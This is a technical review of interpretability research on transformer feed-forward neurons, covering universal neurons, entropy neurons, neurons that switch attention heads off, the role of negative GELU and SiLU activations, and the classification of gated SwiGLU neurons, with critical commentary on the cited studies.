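Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become less common as models grow, which would explain why GPT2-small has so many. But Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small, and its share of universal neurons is less than a third as high. Both models use GELU, and they differ in their training data, how they represent position, and their use of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). If the share can vary more than threefold between GELU models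 of the same shape, a similar gap between a GELU model and a ReLU model would be weak evidence about the activation function's effect.

Applying the measure to SwiGLU models would require comparing the absolute values of the correlations, for both the neurons and the mixtures. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so its correlation with its counterpart in another copy could just as well be −0.9 as 0.9. A search for the highest correlation would miss half of these counterparts.

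### What sets universal neurons apart

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in the distribution of their pre-activations. They typically have a large negative offset, so the pre-activation is below zero on most tokens, but occasionally it is strongly positive. This pattern can be measured with skew, which is how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which is how much its extreme values contribute. A Gaussian has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons are close to both values. A neuron with a pre-activation of −2 on 99% of tokens and 6 on the remaining 1% would have a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98.

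A neuron that detects one uncommon thing would probably show this pattern, but a polysemantic neuron could too. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so these weights would probably have shrunk if they weren't useful.

Gurnee and colleagues use "activation sparsity" for the fraction of a neuron's activations that are above zero, so a higher figure means a less sparse neuron. Elsewhere they call the same quantity activation frequency, which is clearer. A neuron that is positive on 2% of tokens has an activation sparsity of 0.02. On the other 98%, a ReLU neuron with the same pre-activations would output exactly zero, but a GELU neuron outputs small negative values, which this measure leaves out and which may also carry information.

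### Families of universal neurons

The researchers inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activations that disappears once the labels are known:

score = 1 − [ (1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes) ] / Var(v)

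Here v is the neuron's activation and β is the fraction of tokens labeled yes. Suppose that 1% of tokens are commas, that a neuron's activations on commas average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that on other tokens they average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall variance is about 0.267, but the average variance within the two groups is only about 0.020, so the score is about 0.93. Unlike the test for OPT's token detectors, this one accounts for the strength of activations.

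The most common families were these, with layers numbered from 0:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a type of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens beginning with it | Not reported separately |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one, such as containing a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 |
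| Position | Particular positions in the text, regardless of content | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic or context | A topic or type of text, such as medical abstracts, places in Japan, or text that isn't in English | Not reported |

GPT-2 has universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Its unigram neurons resemble the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT, a ReLU model, so neurons of this general kind don't require ReLU. The tests used on the two models differ too much to show whether ReLU makes such neurons more common.

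Unigram neurons are surprising because the model already has an embedding for each token and could store the same information there. But a common word may have several tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it, and the same token can occur inside other words. The token "an", for example, can be the whole word or the beginning of "anagram". Some unigram neurons distinguish these uses, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model uses them as an extension of its embeddings.

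Many unigram neurons have near duplicates within the same model, even though one neuron with a longer output vector would seem to be enough. The researchers consider several explanations, including weight decay, dropout, and leftovers from an earlier stage of training. They found very few neurons with almost identical weights, which they take as support for two other possibilities. The near duplicates may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or each may detect the feature with its own errors, which partly cancel when the model adds their outputs. Because of these near duplicates, the total of 1,253 universal neurons is not a count of distinct features.

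### Neurons that predict and suppress tokens

What activates a neuron is only half of its description. For the other half, Gurnee and colleagues did as Geva and colleagues had done and multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix, which scores the candidate next tokens. In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons affected the vocabulary in one of three ways:

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One such neuron promotes numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
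- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two and raises one part while lowering the other. One of them promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

These patterns are easy to detect automatically. The effects of prediction and suppression neurons across the vocabulary both have high kurtosis, because each neuron strongly affects only a few tokens, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

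The five copies of GPT2-medium have few individual neurons in common, but all five show the same progression of neuron types through the layers. When the researchers computed these statistics for all neurons, universal or not, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons took over in the last few layers. Five Pythia models between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

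Suppression neurons activate more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is more active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

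### Entropy neurons

Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium has the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on the token scores is more even than any other neuron's. It has no later layer to influence, so it isn't immediately obvious why training preserved such large weights.

The neuron acts through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its own standard deviation before the model computes the token scores. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This increases the standard deviation, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream, and all the token scores move closer together. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the model is less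 confident. The neuron is called an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is.

When the researchers fixed the entropy neuron's activation at increasingly high values, entropy rose but the ranking of tokens hardly changed. Another neuron, one layer earlier, has an output vector pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and raising its activation made the model more confident. The researchers caution that setting activations by hand doesn't show how the model uses these neurons on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy.

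Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism more directly in GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, in some cases most of it. They also found that, after training, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions have almost no influence on the token scores, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

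Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Gemma and LLaMA have gated neurons, so this role doesn't depend on plain GELU. Researchers can understand an entropy neuron without a list of texts that activate it, provided that they take the normalisation into account. If they only multiply its output vector by the unembedding matrix, the neuron will seem nearly irrelevant.

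### Neurons that switch attention heads off

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't ignore every token. Heads often put most of their weight on the marker at the start of the text. In GPT2-medium, the vector that the median head copies from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the marker has only 10% left for everything else, so its output becomes much smaller, which effectively switches the head off.

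Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this by computing, from the weights alone, how much each neuron's output vector would increase a later head's attention to the marker. They then tested the layer 4 neuron that scored highest for one of the layer 5 heads. When they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and produced a larger output. They give five more examples of neurons that turn heads on or off.

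These neurons make it harder to say what counts as interpretable. The researchers point out that some features may be difficult to interpret because they take actions inside the model instead of representing something in the text. A person or a language model shown only such a neuron's top-activating examples might find no pattern and record it as uninterpretable, although its function is fairly clear.

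### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. They measured excess correlation over 5 million tokens at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which are 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run. The percentage of universal neurons depended on the threshold:

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
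|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues reported for GPT2-small, because Nandan and colleagues compared one reference copy with each of the others separately instead of averaging a neuron's excess correlation over all four.

The study concludes that universal neurons appear early and then increase steadily, but the increase is modest. At the usual threshold, the share of neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the share at the last. Most universal neurons must therefore have formed in the first quarter of training, before the first checkpoint studied.

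More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was highest in the last two layers, at over 90%, and lowest in the layers before the middle of the network. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as universal.

Nandan and colleagues also set the activations of universal neurons to zero, which increased the loss and changed the model's predictions substantially. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. This would make sense if many of the universal neurons there extend the token embeddings, because all later layers rely on that information.

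Their comparison with other neurons is harder to believe. They report that removing *all* non-universal neurons had a minimal effect, but these make up about 95% of the total, so removing them would delete nearly all the model's feed-forward computation. The result would be more plausible if they had removed a control group about as large as the universal group, but they don't report the size of any such group. Until someone clarifies this, the experiment supports the claim that universal neurons matter but doesn't establish that the others have little effect.

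### Are universal neurons interpretable?

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons to expect universal neurons to be monosemantic. First, *Toy Models of Superposition* found that the most important features in small networks get their own neurons, and the same features should be important in copies trained on the same data. Second, a random combination of features is unlikely to occur twice. With 1,000 features, for example, there are about 166 million possible trios. If every neuron responded to three features chosen at random, the chance that any of the 98,304 neurons in another copy had the same trio as a given neuron would be about 0.06%. If every neuron responded to just one random feature, about 98 would match.

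The second argument is weak because two neurons can have high excess correlation without matching exactly. Suppose two neurons in different copies of the model both respond to the word "on", which accounts for 70% of the variance in each neuron's activations. The other 30% comes from unrelated features that the two don't share. Their correlation is 0.70, so with a baseline of 0.1 both would pass as universal, even though both are polysemantic. Near duplicates that share a common feature but respond to different rare ones are a similar case, and the researchers consider this one of the likelier explanations for duplication.

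Their conclusion that universal neurons "usually have clear interpretations" rests on their inspection and the automated tests. They don't report how many of the 1,253 neurons fit into a family. They also didn't inspect a matched sample of non-universal neurons, so we can't tell from the study how much more interpretable the universal ones are.

We can't infer the share of interpretable neurons from the finding that 1% to 5% are universal. The universal share depends heavily on the threshold, as the follow-up's range of about 2% to 11% shows. Neurons below any threshold may still have a clear meaning. For example, one copy of the model might dedicate a single neuron to a feature that another copy spreads over several, so comparing neurons one by one would find no counterpart.

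*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that separately trained models learn the same features, but in directions that match only after a rotation. The evidence comes from a small two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M. The claim concerns the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so it applies less directly to neurons, which do have one.

Some non-universal neurons in GPT-2 may have a regular function. Almost all the neurons that activate very often have output vectors pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, so when they activate strongly they remove some of what activated them from the residual stream. Most of them are in the first quarter of the network, and they have low excess correlations. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't fully understand this pattern, but it would be odd if these neurons had no coherent role.

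The researchers seem to have become more cautious about their result. In the first version, from January 2024, they counted the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". In the version published that June, they omit this claim and report only that about 1% to 5% of neurons pass a certain threshold, which is all the correlations can establish.

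## Negative values in GELU and SiLU neurons

Researchers often describe a neuron by its positive activations alone and treat it as inactive on all other tokens. This is exact for ReLU, but researchers also do it for models with smoother activation functions, where they have to assume that negative values don't matter. Gurnee and colleagues counted only positive values when they measured how often GPT-2's GELU neurons activate. In its analysis of LLaMA neurons, *Soft Reasoning* (2025) treats a gated neuron as activated only if its gate value is positive after the activation function.

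*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) tests this assumption by removing the negative values of selected neurons and measuring which abilities the models lose. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, which all have SwiGLU neurons. The paper also uses Pythia, which has plain GELU neurons and public checkpoints, to follow changes during training.

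### Wasserstein neurons

The researchers selected neurons by the shape of their pre-activation distributions. Over many tokens, most neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a Gaussian bell curve, but a few have a very different distribution, such as one with several separate peaks. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, named these Wasserstein neurons after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into another. If the distributions were piles of sand, the work would be the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it is moved.

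Kong and colleagues calculated it by running Wikipedia text through the model and recording each neuron's pre-activations. They rescaled these to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured their distance from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. A perfectly Gaussian neuron would score 0. In the standard version of the measure, a neuron whose rescaled pre-activations are −1 on half of all tokens and 1 on the rest would score about 0.54. For most experiments, they selected the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer, about 143 in Llama.

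These neurons tend to have very different pre-activations on tokens whose input vectors are similar. The researchers also measured this directly by comparing the difference in pre-activation with the distance between the inputs for many random pairs of tokens. In every layer of Llama, at least 80% of the top 1% of neurons by this measure were also in the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. They call such neurons "entangled", meaning that they separate inputs that are nearly the same, not that they respond to several unrelated features.

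In Pythia 1.4B, the distinctions are often grammatical. One neuron in the second layer separates "and" from various other tokens, and another separates prepositions from determiners (such as "the" and "a"). These descriptions are based on the pairs of similar tokens that each neuron separates most. Such pairs can reveal patterns that a list of the neuron's strongest activations would miss.

### Clamping the negative side

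On the selected neurons, Kong and colleagues replaced every negative pre-activation with zero just before the activation function:

z′ = max(z, 0)

The clamp leaves positive pre-activations and all weights unchanged. Since GELU and SiLU both map zero to zero, a clamped neuron is inactive wherever a ReLU neuron would be. In the three SwiGLU models, the clamp applies to the gate value, so it removes all activations with a negative gate value, including the positive ones that occur when the linear value is also negative.

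Clamping the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while doubling it in Qwen required clamping the top 5%. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model that gets worse overall will probably also get worse at grammar, so the researchers added a perplexity-matched control. They clamped the neurons with the *lowest* Wasserstein distances until perplexity rose as much as it had with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This required clamping 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 35% to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

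BLiMP and TSE test grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of constructions, while TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering only three, including subject-verb agreement. The table below shows accuracy on both in percent, along with the average over eight multiple-choice benchmarks of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

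| Model | Test | No clamp | 1% Wasserstein | 1% random | Perplexity-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| | Other eight | 73.8 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| | Other eight | 73.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
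| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| | Other eight | 74.9 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

On TSE, clamping just the 1% of neurons classed as Wasserstein neurons brought Llama and Mistral close to guessing. The perplexity-matched control clamped a third or more of the neurons, yet slightly improved both models' scores. Llama's errors on ordinary text also fit a grammatical role for the Wasserstein neurons. Compared with the control, clamping them made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs especially hard to predict, but not nouns, main verbs or adjectives.

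Clamping reduced accuracy on BLiMP by only 2 to 5 points, so the abstract overstates the effect there when it says that clamping "sharply degrades" performance on both grammar benchmarks. Since BLiMP is the broader test, the damage may be concentrated in a few constructions.

The evidence from Qwen is weaker. Clamping its Wasserstein neurons left its BLiMP score only 0.7 points below the perplexity-matched control, and its average on the other eight benchmarks was also slightly below the control. The researchers describe a double dissociation, in which clamping Wasserstein neurons mainly harms grammar and the matched control mainly harms other abilities. Llama and Mistral show this pattern, but Qwen's averages don't.

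### Does the sign matter?

The researchers also changed the positive half of the SiLU curve in the Wasserstein neurons. Replacing it with ReLU's straight line made very little difference, but setting it to zero did more damage than setting the negative half to zero. A description based on positive values would therefore still capture most of what these neurons contribute.

Reversing the sign of negative values did far more damage than setting them to zero. When Kong and colleagues reversed the sign in the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign carries essential information. Some extra damage is expected, because changing −0.2 to +0.2 moves a value twice as far as changing it to 0, but such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model ignores negative values.

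It's less clear how much of the damage from clamping comes from losing information about the text. If a GELU neuron's activation were close to −0.1 on nearly every token, it would add almost the same vector to the residual stream each time. Later layers might depend on that constant contribution, although it wouldn't distinguish one token from another. The clamped control neurons would lose such constants too, but theirs might be smaller. Replacing each neuron's negative values with their average would help settle this.

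### Where and when the effect appears

When the researchers clamped Llama's Wasserstein neurons one layer at a time, clamping the earliest layers damaged grammar most. When they clamped several layers together, the small effects of the separate layers accumulated.

To see how the neurons use their negative range, the researchers took the pairs of similar inputs that each neuron separated most and recorded whether the two pre-activations were both negative, both positive, or opposite in sign. In Pythia 1.4B, at least 30% of these pairs were both negative in every layer except layer 1, and such negative pairs were most common in layer 2. Pairs with two positive values were rare. In Llama, most pairs had opposite signs, but negative pairs were more common in early layers than in later ones.

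Clamping also did more harm in the Llama layers that had more of these both-negative pairs. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because the clamp itself could produce it. If two tokens have gate values of −1 and −3, clamping sets both to zero and the neuron no longer distinguishes them, whereas it still distinguishes tokens with values of 3 and −3.

Counting pairs by their pre-activations also includes differences that have no effect on the model. GELU maps −0.75 to about −0.17 and −3 to about −0.004, so some of the difference between those inputs remains in the output. But it maps both −3 and −7 to almost zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a GELU neuron whose highest pre-activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, are on speech verbs such as "whispered". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, are mostly on "is" and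 "are". The neuron has practically no effect on "is" and "are", much like a ReLU neuron, even though its pre-activations make it look as if it has two opposite meanings. Its average pre-activation is −2, so its negative output is larger in magnitude on a typical token than on those two verbs.

SiLU approaches zero more slowly than GELU as inputs become more negative. For an input of −4, SiLU outputs about −0.07, compared with about −0.0001 for GELU. SiLU therefore preserves more of the differences between strongly negative inputs, so a result about negative values in a SiLU model may not apply equally to a GELU model.

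In the Pythia models, Wasserstein neurons became distinct within the first 25,000 training steps (about 50 billion tokens, or roughly a sixth of training). Pairs with two negative values also quickly became more common in layer 2 of Pythia 1.4B. The researchers then clamped the same 5% of neurons in that model at successive checkpoints. The more these neurons' distributions differed from a Gaussian, the more clamping them reduced grammatical accuracy. Neither control showed this relationship.

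This fits the idea that the model comes to rely on these neurons. But early in training, a model's accuracy on grammar is already close to chance, so no intervention can reduce it by much. Some of the correlation may arise only because accuracy is higher later in training and can fall further.

### Language neurons with negative values

Research on language-specific neurons also found useful neurons that positive-only methods miss. Researchers commonly identify language-specific neurons by measuring how often each neuron's value is positive on text in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of values in seven languages. It selects neurons whose distribution in one language, or a few, hardly overlaps with their distributions in the others. The main experiments cover Llama 3.1 8B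 and SmolLM3-3B, which both use SwiGLU, and compare SiLU outputs before each is multiplied by the linear value. Only about a quarter of these outputs are positive.

Between 63% and 72% of the neurons that this method identified as specific to English had a negative average on English text. When the researchers replaced the English neurons' values with their average over the other languages, Llama's loss on English Wikipedia text rose by 1.47 per token. Doing the same to the English neurons found by two methods that consider only positive values caused no measurable damage. Changing the values of randomly chosen neurons by the same amount produced only about 1% of the damage, so the size of the change can't explain the overall effect.

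The English neurons with negative averages also functioned differently from those with positive averages. Changing 68 of the negative ones switched Llama's output from English to the intended language in 76% of cases, on average over six languages. The same intervention on the 68 positive ones succeeded in only 15%. The positive neurons did better at switching the output to English.

A negative average on English doesn't prove that the negative values carry the information, however. Some language-specific neurons are negative on one language and positive on all the others. If that language is English, the neuron's top positive examples would be text in other languages, and a careful reader could recognise it as a detector of non-English text. A ReLU neuron could detect the same thing. Better evidence against the positive-only method comes from neurons that are negative on all seven languages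 but have a clearly separate range for one of them. The method used to identify language-specific neurons does find some like this, but the switching experiment doesn't test them separately.

### What this means for comparisons with ReLU

A description based on positive examples can be complete for a ReLU neuron, but even a perfect one may leave something out for a GELU or SiLU neuron. For example, a Wasserstein neuron might seem to detect one kind of word while its negative range also distinguishes several others. If researchers applied the same positive-only method to a ReLU model and a SiLU model, they could describe the positive examples equally well in both and still explain less of the SiLU model.

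The importance of negative values varies by neuron. The grammatical effect comes from about 1% of neurons, and clamping a random 1% barely changed any score. For a typical neuron, ignoring negative values may be a reasonable approximation. Those values still matter collectively, since clamping the 40% of Llama's neurons with the most Gaussian distributions lowered the average score on the other eight benchmarks by more than 10 points.

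These results do not show that ReLU neurons are easier to interpret. Kong and colleagues found less unusual structure in the negative range of pre-activations in OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, than in Pythia, but the two models differ in their training data as well as their activation function. The researchers ran no clamping experiment on OPT, where it would have had no effect because ReLU already sets negative values to zero.

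ReLU models learn grammar too, so they must represent these distinctions with positive activations. They might use a few neurons whose top examples make each distinction obvious, or spread each distinction over so many neurons that it is harder to find. To tell which, researchers would need to train models on the same data with different activation functions, then look for the neurons that separate the same pairs of similar words.

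## SwiGLU neurons: reading a gate and two signs

To describe a GELU neuron, we need to know what its input vector responds to and what its output vector does. A gated neuron has two input vectors, the gate vector w₁ and the linear vector w₂. The signs of the gate value and the linear value determine whether the neuron adds its output vector o to the residual stream or subtracts it.

The texts with the strongest positive activations may have nothing in common with those that have the strongest negative ones. When the gate value g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is almost equal to g, so the activation is close to g times the linear value ℓ. We can rewrite that product as

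gℓ = ¼ [ (g + ℓ)² − (g − ℓ)² ]

The activation is therefore strongly positive for inputs that point along w₁ + w₂ and strongly negative for inputs that point along w₁ − w₂. If the two vectors have the same length, these directions are perpendicular. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of the activation. By that count, Shazeer's gated layer of 2,048 neurons has 4,096 features, more than the 3,072 neurons of the ungated layer with the same number of parameters. A rater who saw the positive and negative examples mixed together might call a gated neuron polysemantic even if each group had a clear meaning.

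### Comparing the input vectors with the output vector

One way to simplify the problem is to compare a neuron's output with what it detects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) does this from the weights alone, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

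An ungated neuron has only one such cosine, between its input and output vectors. If it is close to 1, the neuron adds more of what it detected. If it is close to −1, the neuron removes what it detected, and if it is close to 0, the neuron adds something different. A gated neuron has three cosines: gate–linear, gate–output and linear–output.

The signs of two of these cosines are arbitrary, because reversing both the linear vector and the output vector doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream:

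SiLU(w₁ · x) × (−w₂ · x) × (−o) = SiLU(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x) × o

Reversing both the linear and output vectors leaves the neuron's output unchanged, but it flips the signs of the gate–linear and gate–output cosines. The linear–output cosine keeps its sign. A classification can therefore use the sign of the linear–output cosine, but only the size of the gate–output cosine. We can't reverse the gate vector in the same way, because SiLU(3) is about 2.86 while SiLU(−3) is about −0.14.

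Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 in either direction. This gives six input-output classes:

| Linear–output cosine | Gate–output cosine beyond ±0.5 | Gate–output cosine within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Within ±0.5 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

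An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron detects a direction and subtracts it. In conditional enrichment and conditional depletion neurons, the gate vector points in a different direction, so the neuron strengthens or weakens one direction depending on whether the gate's direction is present. A proportional change neuron adds or subtracts the direction that its gate vector detects, in proportion to the linear value. An orthogonal output neuron adds or subtracts a direction unlike either of its input vectors.

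The cosine between the gate and linear vectors doesn't affect a neuron's class. In the ideal cases, the other two cosines determine it, because two input vectors that are both parallel to the output vector must be parallel to each other. With a cutoff of 0.5, they don't always determine it. For example, if the gate vector is (1, 0), the linear vector is (0, 1) and the output vector is (0.71, 0.71), the output has a cosine of 0.71 with both input vectors, although the input vectors are at right angles to each other. Gerstner and Schütze call this "atypical" enrichment. Every class except orthogonal output has a similar atypical form, and the counts below include these neurons in their classes.

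### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has just two coordinates. The first measures how strongly the model expects "review" as the next word, with negative values counting against it, and the second measures how strongly it expects a noun. Ignoring normalisation, take these three neurons:

| Neuron | Gate vector | Linear vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
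| Depletion | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional enrichment | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

For the input (2, 1), the enrichment neuron has a gate value and a linear value of 2. Its activation is SiLU(2) × 2, or about 3.52, so it adds (1.76, 0) and the stream becomes (3.76, 1). The depletion neuron has a linear value of −2 and an activation of −3.52, which reduces the stream to (0.24, 1). The same calculation for two more inputs gives:

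| Stream before | After enrichment | After depletion | After conditional enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3.76, 1) | (0.24, 1) | (2.73, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.87, 1) | (−1.13, 1) | (−1.37, 1) |
| (2, −1) | (3.76, −1) | (0.24, −1) | (1.73, −1) |

In the second row, the enrichment and depletion neurons have a gate value of −1, so their roles reverse. The enrichment neuron weakens the evidence against "review", and the depletion neuron strengthens it. The conditional enrichment neuron strengthens existing evidence for or against "review" when the model predicts a noun. When the model doesn't, as in the third row, the neuron slightly weakens "review". The class names therefore describe what a neuron does when its gate value is positive.

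The depletion neuron could equally have the linear vector (1, 0) and the output vector (−0.5, 0). Its activation for the first input would then be +3.52 instead of −3.52, but every entry in the table would stay the same.

### How common the classes are

Gerstner and Schütze classified all the neurons in 12 models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The two Gemma models have GELU gates and the rest use SwiGLU. The method needs no text, and computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model on a single GPU.

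They give full counts for OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is also public:

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.24% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.07% |

In Llama 3.2 3B, about 75% of neurons are in the orthogonal output class, and more than 80% of the others are conditional enrichment neurons. Chance can't explain these numbers. In OLMo-7B, for example, the vectors have 4,096 entries. Two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a cosine above 0.5 would practically never occur by chance.

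All 12 models show a similar change with depth. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and in layers 7 to 11 of Llama 3.2 3B, about half of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal output class. The median linear–output cosine is positive in these layers and becomes negative in the last few. Depletion neurons mostly occur near the end of the network, and some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in their later-middle layers. The first layer varies widely between models.

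Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers add information related to whatever the text mentions, such as "Dublin" for Ireland, and that late layers remove information that the model doesn't need for its next prediction. One conditional enrichment neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fits the first idea. It activates on "Egypt", all three of its vectors have some connection with Egypt, and it promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". But they didn't test the explanation by removing either group of neurons, so it is still a hypothesis.

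In most neurons, the gate and linear vectors are nearly at right angles. They can still serve as two separate tests for the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If both input vectors were (1, 0), half of all possible inputs would give a positive gate value and a positive linear value. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), only a quarter do, which lets the neuron detect the concept more precisely.

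### Six neurons from OLMo-7B

For their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze chose one neuron from each class. They compared each neuron's three vectors with the model's vocabulary and then looked at its strongest activations in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data.

The enrichment neuron is the easiest to understand. All three of its vectors point towards "review", and it activated most strongly on the line break between an e-book's description and the heading "Reviews". The conditional enrichment neuron does much the same for "well". It activated most strongly on "Oh" in a passage that continued with ", well". Both its input vectors respond to signs that "well" is coming, a form of double checking.

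The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the model isn't already predicting it but is predicting words such as "today" or "nowadays", which makes sense because "these days" means nearly the same thing. In its strongest example, a sentence about how quickly social media tools change ends where "these days" would have fitted well.

The proportional change neuron promotes "when" through *negative* activations. Its output vector points away from "when", so subtracting it makes the word more likely. The activation is negative if "when" is absent from the current prediction but other words about time are present. If those words are absent too, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

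Vectors can be closely related in meaning even when their cosine similarity is low. The orthogonal output neuron promotes "there" after "here or", and its output vector has little cosine similarity to its input vectors, although "here" and "there" are related words. The two input vectors, gate and linear, both respond to "here", although their cosine similarity is only −0.03.

These neurons are not a representative sample, and Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking. They considered only neurons that strongly promote or suppress a related set of tokens, about 0.5% of the model's neurons, and generally took the clearest one in each class. All six are in the last four layers. The typical conditional enrichment neuron is in a much earlier layer, and only 62 of the 122,347 neurons in that class would have qualified. The case studies show that a gated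 neuron can have a clear meaning, but not how often one does.

### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

The sixth case study, a depletion neuron in the last layer, has more than one role. It is also the main example for GLUScope, the tool Gerstner and Schütze built to show a gated neuron's behaviour separately for each combination of signs.

They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, again about 20 million tokens, which took around five days on one GPU. For every neuron and sign combination, they recorded how often the combination occurred, along with the average and extremes of the gate value, its SiLU output, the linear value and the final activation. A neuron's page on the GLUScope website shows these statistics with 16 text examples for each extreme. The website has pages for only a few selected neurons, but the downloadable dataset covers every neuron.

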